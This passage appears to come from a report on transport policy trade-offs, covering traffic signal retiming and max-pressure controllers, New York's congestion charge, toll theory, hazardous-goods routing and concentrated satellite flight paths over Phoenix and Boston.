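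Google's best-known figures for Green Light are projections. Google Research's *Green Light* refers to a "potential for up to 30% reduction in stops" and a 10 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions. The program was available in 20 cities when Maguire wrote *New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably*. Vancouver began a pilot on 17 July 2026 that runs until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

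Boston has published measurements of its signal changes. City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that the city has retimed or coordinated 114 junctions on Google's advice, and that the traffic data company INRIX evaluated the changes. In Michigan, university researchers retimed signals using GPS data from as few as 5 per cent of vehicles, and recalibrated them every few weeks. US DOT's *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026) puts the cost at about $2,500 per junction a year, compared with up to $4,500 for conventional traffic counts and retiming. The table also includes a field test of a max-pressure controller in Jerusalem, which Al Asif and colleagues describe.

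| Place | Junctions | Delay or travel time | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, second phase | Newly retimed junctions | Delay down 13.5% | Unnecessary stops down 20% |
| Farmington Hills, Michigan | 4 | Delay down 30% | Down 40% |
| Royal Oak, Michigan | 9 | Delay down 20% | Down 20% |
| Birmingham, Michigan | 34 | Not reported | Down 20–30% |
| Jerusalem | 1 | Travel time down about 4% | Not reported |

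The Boston figures are averages. At the best sites, delay fell by up to 24 per cent and unnecessary stops by up to 34 per cent. The city estimates that each recommendation saves nearly 4,000 gallons of fuel a year.

These results from real streets are useful, but they may overstate the benefit of the new timings. Boston used the program at congestion hotspots, and a junction picked in a bad month will often improve somewhat by itself. Neither Boston nor US DOT compares the retimed junctions with similar ones left alone. A smoother road can also attract drivers from other routes.

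None of the figures covers pedestrians. Suppose they face a red light for 60 seconds of a 90-second cycle. Someone who arrives at a random moment waits 60²/(2 × 90) = 20 seconds on average. If an engineer lengthens that red by 10 seconds to help the main road, the average wait rises to 27 seconds, an increase of more than a third, even though vehicle delay and stops could both fall.

Fully learned controllers have produced larger gains, mostly in simulation. In one study that Al Asif and colleagues review, reinforcement learning tuned the settings of a max-pressure controller and cut total delay by about 44 per cent compared with the position-based version, while an improved controller without learning cut it by about 10 per cent. Other researchers reward a program for reducing pressure and let it choose the signals. The throughput theorem doesn't automatically cover such a program, because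 nothing forces it to choose the phase with the highest pressure. Al Asif and colleagues suggest keeping a conventional max-pressure rule as a safety mechanism around the learned one. Minimum greens and maximum reds can also act as safeguards, because the controller can enforce them whatever the program's output.

### Counting pedestrians, buses and long waits

The simplest way to protect the three cars on the side street is to count waiting time. Some max-pressure controllers replace the number of cars with the delay during the last time step. If a step lasts 10 seconds, three stopped cars count as 30 seconds, however long they have been there. A running total counts 180 seconds after one minute and 540 after three, so the side street's priority rises as they wait. Another version uses the time that the car at the front of each queue has been travelling, and can combine it with queue length.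 These objectives make a very long wait unlikely, but ruling it out requires a limit on how long a signal can stay red.

To account for bus passengers, a controller can multiply the pressure by the average number of people per waiting vehicle. Suppose ten cars wait on one road, while a bus with 46 passengers and four cars wait on the other, and each car carries one person. If the roads ahead are empty, the first road scores 10 × 1 = 10. The second has 50 people in five vehicles, so it scores 5 × 10 = 50. The downstream queue is still measured in vehicles, because a full bus takes up no more road than an empty one. In simulations, this method made bus trips much faster and delayed private cars only slightly. An older rule gives any waiting bus the green regardless of other traffic, which can cause long delays on the crossing road.

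A signal controller can account for pedestrians through a rule or through its objective. In one design, the controller tracks how long each crossing has been closed and opens it once the wait reaches a limit. A shorter limit cuts pedestrian delay considerably but lets fewer vehicles through. In another design, waiting pedestrians add to the pressure as cars do, but with a lower weight. This gave the lowest total delay per person in simulations, but it has the same weakness as the longest-queue rule. One person at the kerb adds very little pressure compared with 20 cars, so a city that wants to protect that person also needs the time limit.

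How a controller sets the signals depends a good deal on the weight it gives each type of vehicle. One controller for roads with cycle lanes counts a bicycle as 0.22 of a car. When the car queue fills more than 85 per cent of the road, it stops counting bicycles altogether, so cyclists have no influence on the signals when the junction is busiest.

Hardly any of these objectives include people who aren't travelling. Green-Pressure is an exception. It gives lorries and buses extra weight because they pollute more when they stop and start. In simulation it reduced both emissions and total travel time. Its designers acknowledged that a city using it would be rewarding the dirtiest vehicles with the shortest waits.

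Al Asif and colleagues found that most controllers add only one other group of road users to the usual count of cars. Nobody has yet shown that a single rule can weigh drivers, bus passengers, cyclists and pedestrians together while keeping the throughput guarantee.

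## New York's congestion charge

A congestion charge limits traffic with a price instead of a queue at red lights. Since January 2025, New York has charged drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan.

### The corrective toll

In Pigou's two-road example, one more car on the narrow road delays the x drivers already there by a total of x/1000 minutes. A corrective toll charges each driver for the delay they would cause at the best split, where x is 500, so the toll is equivalent to 500/1000 = 0.5 minutes.

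Drivers then compare a cost of x/1000 + 0.5 on the narrow road with a cost of 1 on the wide one. At 400 cars, the narrow road costs 0.9, so more drivers choose it. At 600, it costs 1.1, so some drivers switch to the wide road. The two roads cost the same at 500 cars.

If each car on the narrow road also does the residents harm worth 0.4 minutes, the toll has to cover both that harm and the delay to other drivers. The best number of cars on the narrow road is now 300, where one more car delays other drivers by 0.3 minutes, so the toll is worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 minutes. With that toll, travel time plus toll is the same on both roads when 300 drivers take the narrow road and 700 the wide one. In *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks*, Griesbach, Harks and colleagues (2025) credit Beckmann and his co-authors (1956) with the general rule that drivers' own choices produce the system optimum if they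 pay the difference between the full marginal cost of a trip and the part they already bear.

The toll by itself doesn't leave these drivers better off. Before it, every trip took 1 minute. Afterwards, half the drivers still take 1 minute on the wide road. The other 500 take half a minute on the narrow road, but pay a toll worth half a minute of their time. The revenue is therefore worth the same as the 250 driver-minutes saved (500 × 0.5), so drivers gain only if the money is spent on something they want.

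The derivation also assumes that a minute is worth the same to everyone. If each driver values a minute at 40 cents, the toll is 20 cents. Suppose instead that half value it at 60 cents and half at 20. The 20-cent toll still splits the traffic 500/500, but the half-minute saved on the narrow road is worth 30 cents to the first group and only 10 to the second, so the first group pays the toll and the second takes the wide road. This minimises the monetary cost of delay, but people with higher incomes can usually pay more to save a minute, so their time counts for more in the total.

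A planner also has to know the costs. If the harm is 0.4 minutes per car but the planner estimates it at 0.1, the toll is 0.55, and 450 cars pass the houses instead of 300.

### What drivers pay

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's subway and most of its buses, collects the charge through an affiliate. According to the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), the charge applies to vehicles entering the streets of Manhattan at or below 60th Street. Vehicles that stay on the FDR Drive or the West Side Highway, which run along the rivers, pay nothing. The peak period runs from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. at weekends, and the overnight rate is a quarter of the peak rate.

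| Vehicle | Peak charge |
|---|---|
| Car | $9 a day |
| Large truck with more than one unit | $21.60 |
| Uber or Lyft | $1.50 a trip, paid by the passenger |
| Taxi | $0.75 a trip, paid by the passenger |

The car charge will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC*. State law exempts emergency vehicles and vehicles carrying people with disabilities, and low-income drivers can apply for a discount.

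The charge is a rough approximation of the corrective toll. A car that crosses one corner of the zone pays as much as one that drives around in it all afternoon, and the price at noon is the same whether the streets are jammed or clear. The price also reflects a legal requirement to raise enough net revenue to fund $15 billion of transit and commuter rail projects. By the end of October 2025, the charge had brought in $573 million, or $468 million after operating expenses.

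The charge remains in force, although the federal government has tried to end it. On 3 March 2026 a federal judge ruled that transport officials had no authority to rescind their earlier approval (Washington Examiner, *Judge rules NYC congestion pricing legal in battle with federal government*, 2026). The government appealed in June, arguing among other things that an agency can change its mind about an approval (Colon, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, 2026). In July an appeals court turned down a separate challenge by two suburban counties (Uebelacker, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*, 2026). A suit by the town of Hempstead, on Long Island, was still pending in October (Colon, *MTA Attorneys Accuse Feds Of Ethical Breach In Congestion Pricing Lawsuit*, 2026). In November, in a reversal, the same administration offered $100 million in grants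 for traffic programmes in other large cities, including charges like New York's (Nessen, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, 2026).

### Traffic and speeds in the first year

Most of the published figures come from the MTA, which depends on the revenue and has an interest in showing success. However, its evaluation specifies its comparisons and includes some results unfavourable to the charge.

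| Measure, 2025 | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone or its free highways, January–October | down 11% | October counts from 2022 and 2023, adjusted for season |
| Miles driven in the zone, January–September | down 7.1% | same months of 2024 |
| Speed in the zone and on its free highways, peak toll hours, January–October | up 4.6% | same months of 2024 |
| Morning speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone, January–October | up 23% | same months of 2024 |
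| Bus speed in the zone, January–September | up 2.3% | same months of 2024 |
| Subway trips into the zone, January–September | up 9% | same months of 2024 |

The fall in entries is large, at 8 to 14 per cent in every month, but the baseline is an estimate. Officials counted about 640,000 vehicles on a typical October weekday before the charge, then used seasonal patterns at bridges and tunnels to estimate what traffic would have been in each month without it. If traffic had risen or fallen since 2023 for other reasons, the estimate would be off by that amount. Nessen reports a more recent MTA figure, a 15 per cent fall in Manhattan traffic, but gives no comparison period, so the figure doesn't show that the effect has grown.

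The estimate of miles driven is reported to one decimal place, but it is less certain than that implies. The MTA averages the results of two models that the data company StreetLight runs on different vehicle data. One shows a fall of about 3.7 per cent and the other a fall of 10.5 per cent.

Speeds rose much more at the entrances than inside the zone. In the Holland Tunnel from New Jersey, the average morning speed rose from 10.8 to 16.2 miles an hour, which cut the time to drive a mile from 5.6 minutes to 3.7. Morning speeds on three main roads leading towards the zone also rose by 6 to 15 per cent. Inside the zone, speeds rose by 4.6 per cent, or less than half a mile an hour. Double-parked trucks, construction and people crossing also delay traffic there, and a charge on entry doesn't address them.

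Before-and-after comparisons can't separate the charge from everything else that changed between 2024 and 2025. A comparison with similar cities over the same months would be stronger evidence. Still, the timing of the changes is hard to explain without the charge. Weekday vehicle entries were above their October 2023 level only in the hour before the peak rate starts at 5 a.m., and they fell most in the two hours after it starts. Passenger cars shifted this way, but trucks and taxis did not. The MTA counts the shift as a benefit because the streets have room at that hour, though the added traffic noise might disturb people sleeping nearby.

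### Transit, crashes and air quality

The rise in transit use is weak evidence that drivers switched. Subway trips into the zone rose 9 per cent, but ridership across all the MTA's services rose 10 per cent between January and August, and the MTA says the subway increase continued an earlier trend. The Regional Plan Association's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later* reports that subway and bus ridership each rose 7 per cent through December. METRO Magazine's *Manhattan Congestion Relief Zone Sees Traffic Reduction* (2026) reports a rise of only 1.1 per cent for the wider region, including northern New Jersey and Long Island, in the last quarter of 2025 from a year earlier.

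The MTA's first-anniversary announcement, *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), reports 7 per cent fewer crashes and 8 per cent fewer traffic injuries. If these figures compare the zone in 2025 with 2024, crashes fell about as much as driving did, and each mile driven was roughly as dangerous as before, although fewer people were hurt.

The evidence on air quality conflicts. According to the announcement, pollution in the zone fell 22 per cent. Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing* traces that figure to a Cornell study of particulates. The evaluation the MTA released the same day used the city's air monitors to compare spring 2025 with the two previous springs, inside the zone and elsewhere, and found no significant change. Fine particles in the zone averaged 8.1 micrograms per cubic metre in spring 2023, 8.2 in 2024 and 7.8 in 2025. The fall of about 5 per cent from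 2024 could easily be chance.

The two studies may have measured different things, since the MTA used seasonal averages and short peaks can change more. But the charge seems unlikely to have cut average particulates by 22 per cent. Even if every particle in the air came from vehicles in the zone, 7 per cent less driving would remove only about 7 per cent of them. In fact, many come from heating, restaurant kitchens and construction. The MTA also reports a 6.1 per cent fall in greenhouse gas emissions, but this is not independent evidence because it was calculated from the estimated miles driven. In August 2026 a columnist on Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing* page argued that the charge "was never about air quality", citing a new report by the city's health department.

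### London and Stockholm

Older charges in Stockholm and London show that a lasting fall in traffic doesn't guarantee a lasting rise in speed. When Stockholm tried a charge in the first half of 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most of that traffic returned when the trial ended, but the city made the charge permanent in 2007, and traffic fell again and stayed about a fifth below its original level for years. London's charge began in 2003 and cut congestion by about 30 per cent in its first year. By 2007 delays were back to about their old level, even though considerably fewer vehicles were entering the zone than before the charge. Transport for London blamed this mainly on roadworks and on changes that gave road space to buses and pedestrians. New York would therefore need to keep measuring both traffic and speed, but the MTA stopped updating its comparison of entries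 with the baseline after the first year, according to the US Transportation Research Board.

### Trucks in the Bronx

A charge on one area can push traffic into another. In the two-road example, suppose the houses stand beside the wide road and the planner can toll only the narrow one. A toll of 0.5 minutes, which is best for drivers, sends 500 cars past the houses and brings the total cost to 950. The toll that minimises the total cost is 0.3 minutes, which leaves 700 cars on the narrow road and sends 300 past the houses, for a total of 910.

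A truck going from New Jersey to Long Island can cross lower Manhattan or take the George Washington Bridge and the Cross Bronx Expressway through the Bronx. If a truck and its driver cost $1.50 a minute, a charge of $21.60 makes a detour of up to 14 minutes worthwhile. Before the launch, an official environmental assessment forecast that the charge would add between 50 and about 700 trucks a day at one point on the Cross Bronx, depending on which of several toll plans was used. The Federal Highway Administration nevertheless declared that the programme would have no significant environmental impact, according to the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling Program* page.

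New York committed $100 million to projects in communities that might get more trucks and already had high levels of pollution and chronic disease. It will spend the money even if truck traffic there does not increase. The city also expanded a programme to replace older, dirtier trucks, and the charge pays for extra air monitoring beside six highways where the models predicted more traffic. A seventh site, near the Van Wyck Expressway in Queens, serves as a comparison because officials expected no change there.

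| Highway | All vehicles, spring 2024 to spring 2025 | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross Bronx Expressway | −7.4% | −4.3% |
| Major Deegan Expressway, Bronx | −7.1% | −9.2% |
| Trans-Manhattan Expressway | +1.2% | −2.2% |
| Brooklyn-Queens Expressway | −5.0% | −10.2% |
| Staten Island Expressway | −0.1% | −4.0% |
| FDR Drive, three points | +0.9% to +3.2% | not allowed |
| Van Wyck Expressway (comparison) | −0.2% | −7.4% |

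Truck traffic fell on every highway that allows trucks, including the Van Wyck, the comparison site, where the charge should have had no effect. Trucks fell 7.4 per cent there, so something else was probably reducing truck traffic that spring, and the wider fall is not clear evidence against the forecast. If the Cross Bronx had followed the Van Wyck, it would have carried about 21,700 trucks a day, but it carried about 22,500, some 700 more. By the same calculation, the Trans-Manhattan Expressway, which leads from the George Washington Bridge towards the Bronx, carried about 1,700 more than expected.

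Those gaps are probably much larger than the number of trucks the charge diverted. The MTA estimates that only about 500 fewer trucks entered the zone each weekday in October 2025 than a year earlier, so the charge can hardly have sent 1,700 round it. Most of the gap more likely comes from the counts, which at most sites last about 50 hours, and from using a single highway as the comparison. If all 500 trucks had moved to the Cross Bronx, its truck traffic would have risen by about 2 per cent. The data rule out a large diversion but can't show whether a few hundred trucks were diverted.

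Air measurements are consistent with this. Nitrogen dioxide, the monitored pollutant that best tracks exhaust, rose and fell at the six highway sites much as it did near the Van Wyck. Outside the city, three of six monitors recorded higher levels in early 2025 than in the first quarter of any of the previous three years. Two of these were in Hudson County, New Jersey, across the river from the zone, but the third was in Connecticut. The roadside monitor in Fort Lee, at the end of the George Washington Bridge, recorded levels within its usual range. Weather therefore seems a more likely cause of the increases than diverted traffic.

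The clearest sign of diversion is on the FDR Drive, which is exempt from the charge and runs past the Lower East Side. It carried about 3,900 more vehicles a day at the point where traffic grew most. But StreetLight estimates that driving on the exempt highways fell slightly over the first nine months of the year, so even this sign is uncertain.

### A charge around central Berlin

Griesbach and colleagues modelled what happens when drivers can avoid a charge but cannot stop driving. Their model of central Berlin has more than 28,000 road segments and 168,000 trips. The charged area lies inside the Ringbahn, a railway that circles the inner city. Drivers whose route uses a road in this area pay once, however often they enter and leave. The researchers computed the user equilibrium at 101 prices and used distance driven as a stand-in for emissions.

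The charge reduced the number of drivers using the centre by at most 2.4 per cent and emissions there by at most 1.4 per cent. Emissions across the network rose slightly because some drivers took longer routes to avoid the fee. Total travel time rose by up to 0.2 per cent.

Suppose 100 drivers each take a 10-kilometre route with 4 kilometres inside the charged area, and a charge moves 20 of them to a 12-kilometre route around it. Driving inside the area falls from 400 to 320 kilometres, so a city that measured only that area would report a 20 per cent cut, but total driving rises from 1,000 to 1,040 kilometres.

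In the same network, a carbon price works better than a charge on the centre. It cuts total emissions by up to 4.2 per cent, because drivers pay for every kilometre and gain nothing by detouring around the centre. The central charge also achieves little because many trips in the centre start or end there, and those drivers can't avoid it by changing route.

In the model every trip is still made by car, whereas New York's drivers can take the subway or stay at home. If five of the remaining 80 drivers in the example gave up the trip, driving would fall by another 50 kilometres, which more than offsets the detours. New York's charge may therefore have lowered total emissions, but the published estimates cover only the zone and its free highways, where a saving is most likely to appear.

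### Who pays and who gains

The $9 daily charge is flat, so it takes a larger share of a smaller income. Someone who drives into the zone on 230 days a year pays $2,070, which is about 5 per cent of a $40,000 salary and 1 per cent of a $200,000 one. The benefit to drivers also rises with the value of their time. A driver whose time is worth 50 cents a minute has to save 18 minutes a day to break even, while a van carrying workers whose time costs their employer $2 a minute has to save only four and a half.

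Supporters reply that the money goes to people who don't drive in. The MTA's list of projects the charge may fund includes $974 million for extending the Second Avenue subway towards East Harlem and $929 million for making stations accessible to disabled passengers. Bus passengers also get slightly faster trips without paying extra. These benefits help a low-paid worker who takes the bus, but not one who has to drive because their shift starts when few trains run. The low-income discount and cheaper overnight rate reduce the charge for that driver but don't remove it.

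Suburban drivers object that they pay for a transit system built mainly for the city. Two suburban counties argued in court that the charge was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel, but an appeals court rejected both claims, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*. The ruling settles those legal claims but leaves open whether the charge is fair. Some of the money will buy new trains for the MTA's suburban railways. The list of projects includes none for New Jersey's transit agency, although drivers using the Holland Tunnel have had the largest gain in speed.

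Residents beside the Cross Bronx pay no charge to live there and save no time on the bridges. The $100 million has one advantage for them, which is that it arrives without proof that trucks were diverted, and traffic counts could hardly provide that proof. But the amount is the same whether 50 extra trucks come or 700. Officials list the cheaper overnight rate among the measures that help the region, and it was meant to benefit truck traffic too, but trucks show no sign of delaying trips to use it. A toll that reflected harm to residents would charge trucks for the streets they pass on the detour as well as the ones they avoid.

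## Flight paths concentrated over the same homes

Whoever designs a flight path also decides which homes lie under it. Satellite navigation has made that choice far more exact. New routes save fuel and make traffic easier for controllers to handle, but they can send aircraft over the same narrow strip of housing all day. The residents underneath, like people who live beside a road detour, have little say in the route.

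### From wide corridors to narrow tracks

Pilots used to navigate mainly by radio beacons on the ground and by compass headings from air traffic controllers. Controllers gave these headings at slightly different moments and aircraft turned at slightly different places, so flights from one runway spread out over a wide area. A satellite-based route is a series of waypoints, map positions that designers can put almost anywhere. The autopilot usually flies from one waypoint to the next, so every aircraft turns in nearly the same place.

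The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages US airspace, counts an aircraft as following a conventional route if it stays within two nautical miles of the centre line, and a satellite-based route if it stays within one, according to GAO's *Aircraft Noise* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office. If the same flights are spread evenly over half the width, twice as many pass over each home underneath.

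In 2010, jets leaving runway 33L at Boston's Logan Airport fanned out over the suburbs. By 2015 they followed five distinct tracks, according to radar data in *Block 2 Procedure Recommendations for Boston Logan Airport Community Noise Reduction* (Hansman, Salgueiro and colleagues, 2021). Jet departures from that runway had fallen from about 69 a day to 66, so growth in traffic can't explain the concentration.

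The new routes were meant to save flying time and fuel by taking more direct paths. They were meant to make flights more predictable, which reduces controllers' work and lets more aircraft safely use the same airspace. Precision can also reduce noise if designers put the narrow track over water or factories. But the most direct route may cross a residential district, and then saving fuel conflicts with keeping homes quiet.

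### Phoenix in 2014

For years the FAA had routed flights at Phoenix Sky Harbor, one of the busiest US airports, over industrial and agricultural land where it could. The city used zoning to keep housing away from those routes, and spent hundreds of millions of dollars buying or soundproofing the worst-affected homes.

On 18 September 2014 the FAA introduced new satellite-based routes. One ran above a major avenue, several historic neighbourhoods and public parks. Air traffic over these areas was expected to quadruple, with jets making up 85 per cent of the increase. In the next two weeks the airport received more noise complaints than in the whole previous year. Residents said the noise rattled their windows, kept them awake and stopped them from talking outdoors.

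The FAA's model had predicted a "potentially controversial" increase in noise over 25 historic properties and 19 parks, but the agency concluded that the impact would not be significant and exempted the routes from further environmental review. It had discussed the routes mainly with a junior employee of the city's aviation department, who had warned that he couldn't speak for the city on environmental matters. Airport managers saw the FAA's environmental conclusions the day before the routes opened.

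The city and a group of historic neighbourhoods sued. In *City of Phoenix, Arizona v. Huerta* (2017), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FAA's approval had been arbitrary. At other airports, including Boston's, the agency had treated a five-decibel rise in fairly quiet areas as likely to be highly controversial, but in Phoenix it said the opposite without explaining why. The court also found that the FAA had failed to consult the right officials or tell the public. One of the three judges dissented, but only because the city had sued more than half a year after the deadline.

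The city had proposed flying the old routes with the new technology instead. It estimated that this would cost airlines $700,000 a year in extra fuel, and that the new routes exposed 40,000 more residents to noise loud enough to disrupt speech. If both estimates are right, the airlines were saving about $17.50 a year for each of those residents. These are one side's figures in a lawsuit, but they show that the track's location caused at least as much of the trouble as its narrowness.

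After the ruling, the two sides agreed on a two-step plan and jointly petitioned the court for a rehearing. In response, the D.C. Circuit's *City of Phoenix, Arizona v. Huerta* (2018) amended the ruling in February 2018 to cover only departure routes. The first step of the plan gave westbound flights nine new departure procedures, the last of which took effect on 24 May 2018. A neighbourhood leader told KJZZ (2018), a local radio station, that all the western departures were back on their earlier tracks, but the FAA's *Phoenix (PHX) Community Engagement Update Archive* describes them as approximating the old routes. The second step required the FAA only to consider comments on routes in the rest of the area.

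Complaint totals are a poor measure of how many people the change affected. Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport's *2018 Annual Noise Report* counts 264,300 comments since the change, but they came from only 2,289 households, an average of about 115 each. That suggests intense annoyance in some homes.

Courts have not generally treated narrow flight paths as unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2018) rejected a challenge to new routes in Southern California because it found the FAA's environmental analysis reasonable and its procedure sound.

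### How a busy flight path passes the noise test

The FAA judges noise by the day-night average sound level, which combines the loudness, number and timing of flights over an average day of the year. If every flight is equally loud, the formula is

average level = L + 10 · log₁₀(N) − 49.4

where L is the sound of one flight in decibels, compressed into a single second, and N is the number of flights a day. A flight between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. counts as ten. The last term spreads the sound over the 86,400 seconds in a day.

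Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of flights always adds 3 decibels, whether that means ten more aircraft or several hundred. The FAA calls an increase significant if it is at least 1.5 decibels and the resulting average is 65 or more. It reports, but does not call significant, an increase of 3 decibels if the resulting average is between 60 and 65, or 5 decibels if it is between 45 and 60. The table applies these rules to a home where each flight reaches 85 decibels, which GAO compares to the sound of a waste disposal unit.

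| Flights a day | Average level | Increase | FAA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 120 | 50.4 to 56.4 dB | 6 dB | Reportable |
| 120 to 240 | 56.4 to 59.4 dB | 3 dB | None |
| 240 to 480 | 59.4 to 62.4 dB | 3 dB | Reportable |
| 480 to 960 | 62.4 to 65.5 dB | 3 dB | Significant |

In the second row, a household gets 120 more aircraft a day and the FAA doesn't have to report any change. It would take about 865 daytime flights, roughly one a minute from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., to raise the home's average to 65 decibels. The first row has the same fourfold increase as Phoenix, where the real rise in noise was probably larger because jets joined a flight path that only propeller aircraft had used.

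The formula also averages noise over the year, which hides how much it varies from day to day. Runway use depends on the wind, so a home might have 200 flights overhead on three days in ten and none on the others. Its score is the same as if it had 60 flights every day, which is about 5 decibels lower than the score for a busy day.

The 65-decibel threshold also rests on old evidence about how people react to noise. In research updated by the government in 1992, about 12 per cent of people exposed to that level were highly annoyed. In an FAA survey published in 2021, the share was between 60 and 71 per cent. At 50 decibels it was between 15 and 23 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent in the earlier research. The two studies used different methods, and the earlier one also covered other transport noise, so part of the increase may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

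GAO examined new routes at 13 airports, and the FAA had found no significant noise impact at 12 of them. The exception was Chicago O'Hare, which was also getting new runways. FAA officials told GAO that the agency didn't understand at first what concentrated flight paths would mean for communities, because the predicted changes in average noise were so small. GAO recommended also using other measures, such as the change in the number of flights overhead, and the FAA agreed.

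### Another plan for Phoenix

In April 2026 the FAA (2026) published a draft assessment of new routes for Sky Harbor and nine smaller airports nearby. The plan does not change the number of flights, so every predicted change in noise comes from moving or narrowing flight paths.

| Predicted effect in 2027 | People |
|---|---|
| Increase of 5 dB or more, to between 45 and 60 dB | 65,674 |
| Decrease of 5 dB or more, from between 45 and 60 dB | 28,065 |
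| Net rise in people exposed to at least 45 dB | 86,384 |
| Significant increase | 0 |

More than twice as many people get a large increase in noise as a large decrease, and the number exposed to at least 45 decibels rises by 10 per cent. So more precise routes don't always disturb fewer people. The draft concludes that there is no significant noise impact, and counts concentrated tracks as significant only if they push noise past the official thresholds. It acknowledges that people may notice and care about smaller changes.

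The FAA says the plan is unrelated to the 2015 lawsuit and will not change the western departure routes before 43rd Avenue. In August 2026, Arizona's two senators asked the FAA to redo the draft and either keep the points that departing aircraft must pass before turning over housing or disperse and rotate the routes (Ryan, 2026, *Arizona Senators Seek Changes To Phoenix Flight Path Plan*). Their letter also cited 86,384 as the number of people with reportable increases, but in the draft that figure is the net rise in the last table.

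The new routes are not yet in use. After many public comments, the FAA moved the planned start from February to 10 June 2027 and said it would look at alternatives for several sensitive areas, according to Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport's *Area Federal Aviation Administration Modernization Project* (2026).

### A hundred trucks and two routes

Better noise measures would still leave open how to divide the noise. The routing of dangerous goods raises the same question in a simpler form. Suppose 100 trucks carry chlorine from a factory to a port, and each is equally likely to leak. One route passes 1,000 people and the other passes 1,100. If x trucks take the first route, the total exposure, counted as one person passed by one truck, is

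1,000x + 1,100 · (100 − x) = 110,000 − 100x

This is a straight line, so its lowest point is at one end, as it was for the program that treated travel times as fixed. The plan with the least total exposure, 100,000, sends every truck past the first group, and nobody on the second route bears any risk. An even split raises the total by 5 per cent, to 105,000, but halves the risk to each person in the first group.

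Both plans are reasonable. The first minimises total harm, while the second accepts slightly more harm so that one group doesn't bear all of it. Better estimates of leaks or population won't settle which to choose, because the total doesn't measure how the harm is distributed.

Researchers who study these shipments add fairness as a constraint. Gopalan, Kolluri, Batta and Karwan proposed it in the journal Operations Research in 1990. Their model divides a region into zones, adds up the risk that all the trips impose on each zone, and minimises total risk while keeping the difference between any two zones below a cap. They found that a modest increase in total risk could buy a high degree of fairness. In the example, measuring risk as trucks passing each person, the results are:

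| Largest difference allowed | Trucks on the first route | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trucks | 100 | 100,000 |
| 40 trucks | 70 | 103,000 |
| 20 trucks | 60 | 104,000 |
| None | 50 | 105,000 |

The designer has to decide what to equalise. If the cap applies to each zone's total risk, a village of 100 people can have ten times as many trucks as a town of 1,000, even though each villager then faces ten times the risk. A cap can also be impossible to meet for the houses beside the factory gate, because every truck has to pass them whichever route it takes afterwards. Similarly, Hansman and colleagues expect changes to satellite routes to make little difference near a runway, because aircraft there have hardly begun to turn.

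### Boston's search for alternatives

In 2016 Massport, the public authority that owns Logan Airport, and the FAA announced a joint study of Boston's flight routes with scientists at MIT (Massport and FAA, 2016). Massport noted that Logan had 100,000 fewer flights than at its peak, but that some people living under a satellite-guided route faced persistent noise whenever the route was in use.

The researchers split their proposals into two groups. Those in the first, published in 2017 as *Block 1 Procedure Recommendations for Logan Airport Community Noise Reduction*, were expected to clearly reduce noise without moving it from one community to another. The second group, in the 2021 report, included changes that would make some places quieter and others louder, and MIT left it to the communities to request those changes.

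For the busy approach to runway 4R, the team looked for a path that would expose fewer people to noise of at least 60 decibels when a Boeing 737 flew over.

| Approach to runway 4R | People exposed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Current straight path | 32,232 | None |
| Late turn from over the harbour | 11,682 | Turns too close to the runway |
| Angled path | 32,446 | Airlines consider it less safe |
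| Above a highway | 38,353 | The noise is wider than the road |

The path over the harbour would have spared 20,550 people, but pilots would have had to finish a sharp turn about 1.5 nautical miles from the runway. Airlines train them to be flying straight and level by about 3 nautical miles out. Controllers would also have had to merge these aircraft very late with others not equipped to fly the curve. MIT recommended keeping the straight path.

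Residents had asked for the angled path so that aircraft could alternate between several approaches, an idea they called the "Strings of the Harp". Used alone, the angled path exposes less than 1 per cent more people than the straight one. But alternating would affect more people overall, because everybody under either path would be exposed on some days.

The proposals for departures from runway 33L were explicitly meant to spread the noise. MIT counted the people who would have at least 50 noticeable flights on one of the runway's busiest days. It chose this measure because it matched over 80 per cent of complaint locations at four airports. The existing routes put 335,823 people in that group. The number would rise to 340,974 if each aircraft turned on reaching 3,000 feet, and to 356,864 if controllers directed each turn by radio. Controllers and airlines opposed both changes, mainly because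 they would make flights less predictable and add to the workload.

Counting the people above a threshold can favour either concentrating flights or spreading them out. Suppose 120 flights a day pass over 1,000 people, and the threshold lies between 40 and 60 flights a day. Splitting the flights equally between two groups of that size gives each group 60 and doubles the number of people above the threshold. If the flights are split among three groups, each gets 40 and nobody is above the threshold, although three times as many people now hear aircraft.

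MIT eventually recommended moving a waypoint so that departures from runway 33L would start to fan out one nautical mile from the runway. A similar change for runway 27 was expected to spread the noise and reduce the number of people exposed. Both changes needed FAA approval. In reply to a request from local representatives, the FAA wrote that it could not commit to developing a dispersed departure for 33L but was still working with MIT. In its review of MIT's proposals, the FAA also rejected limiting them to periods of light traffic, because those periods are mostly at night, when departures normally use another runway to reduce noise.

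People can also object when a route is moved over water. MIT recommended a new approach to runway 22L that would keep arrivals off the populated North Shore by crossing the narrow causeway to Nahant, a small coastal town. At a public session of the Massport Community Advisory Committee (2021), one participant worried that Nahant would suffer more than other places, and another asked about noise on its beaches, which a count of residents doesn't measure.

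### Alternating runways at Heathrow

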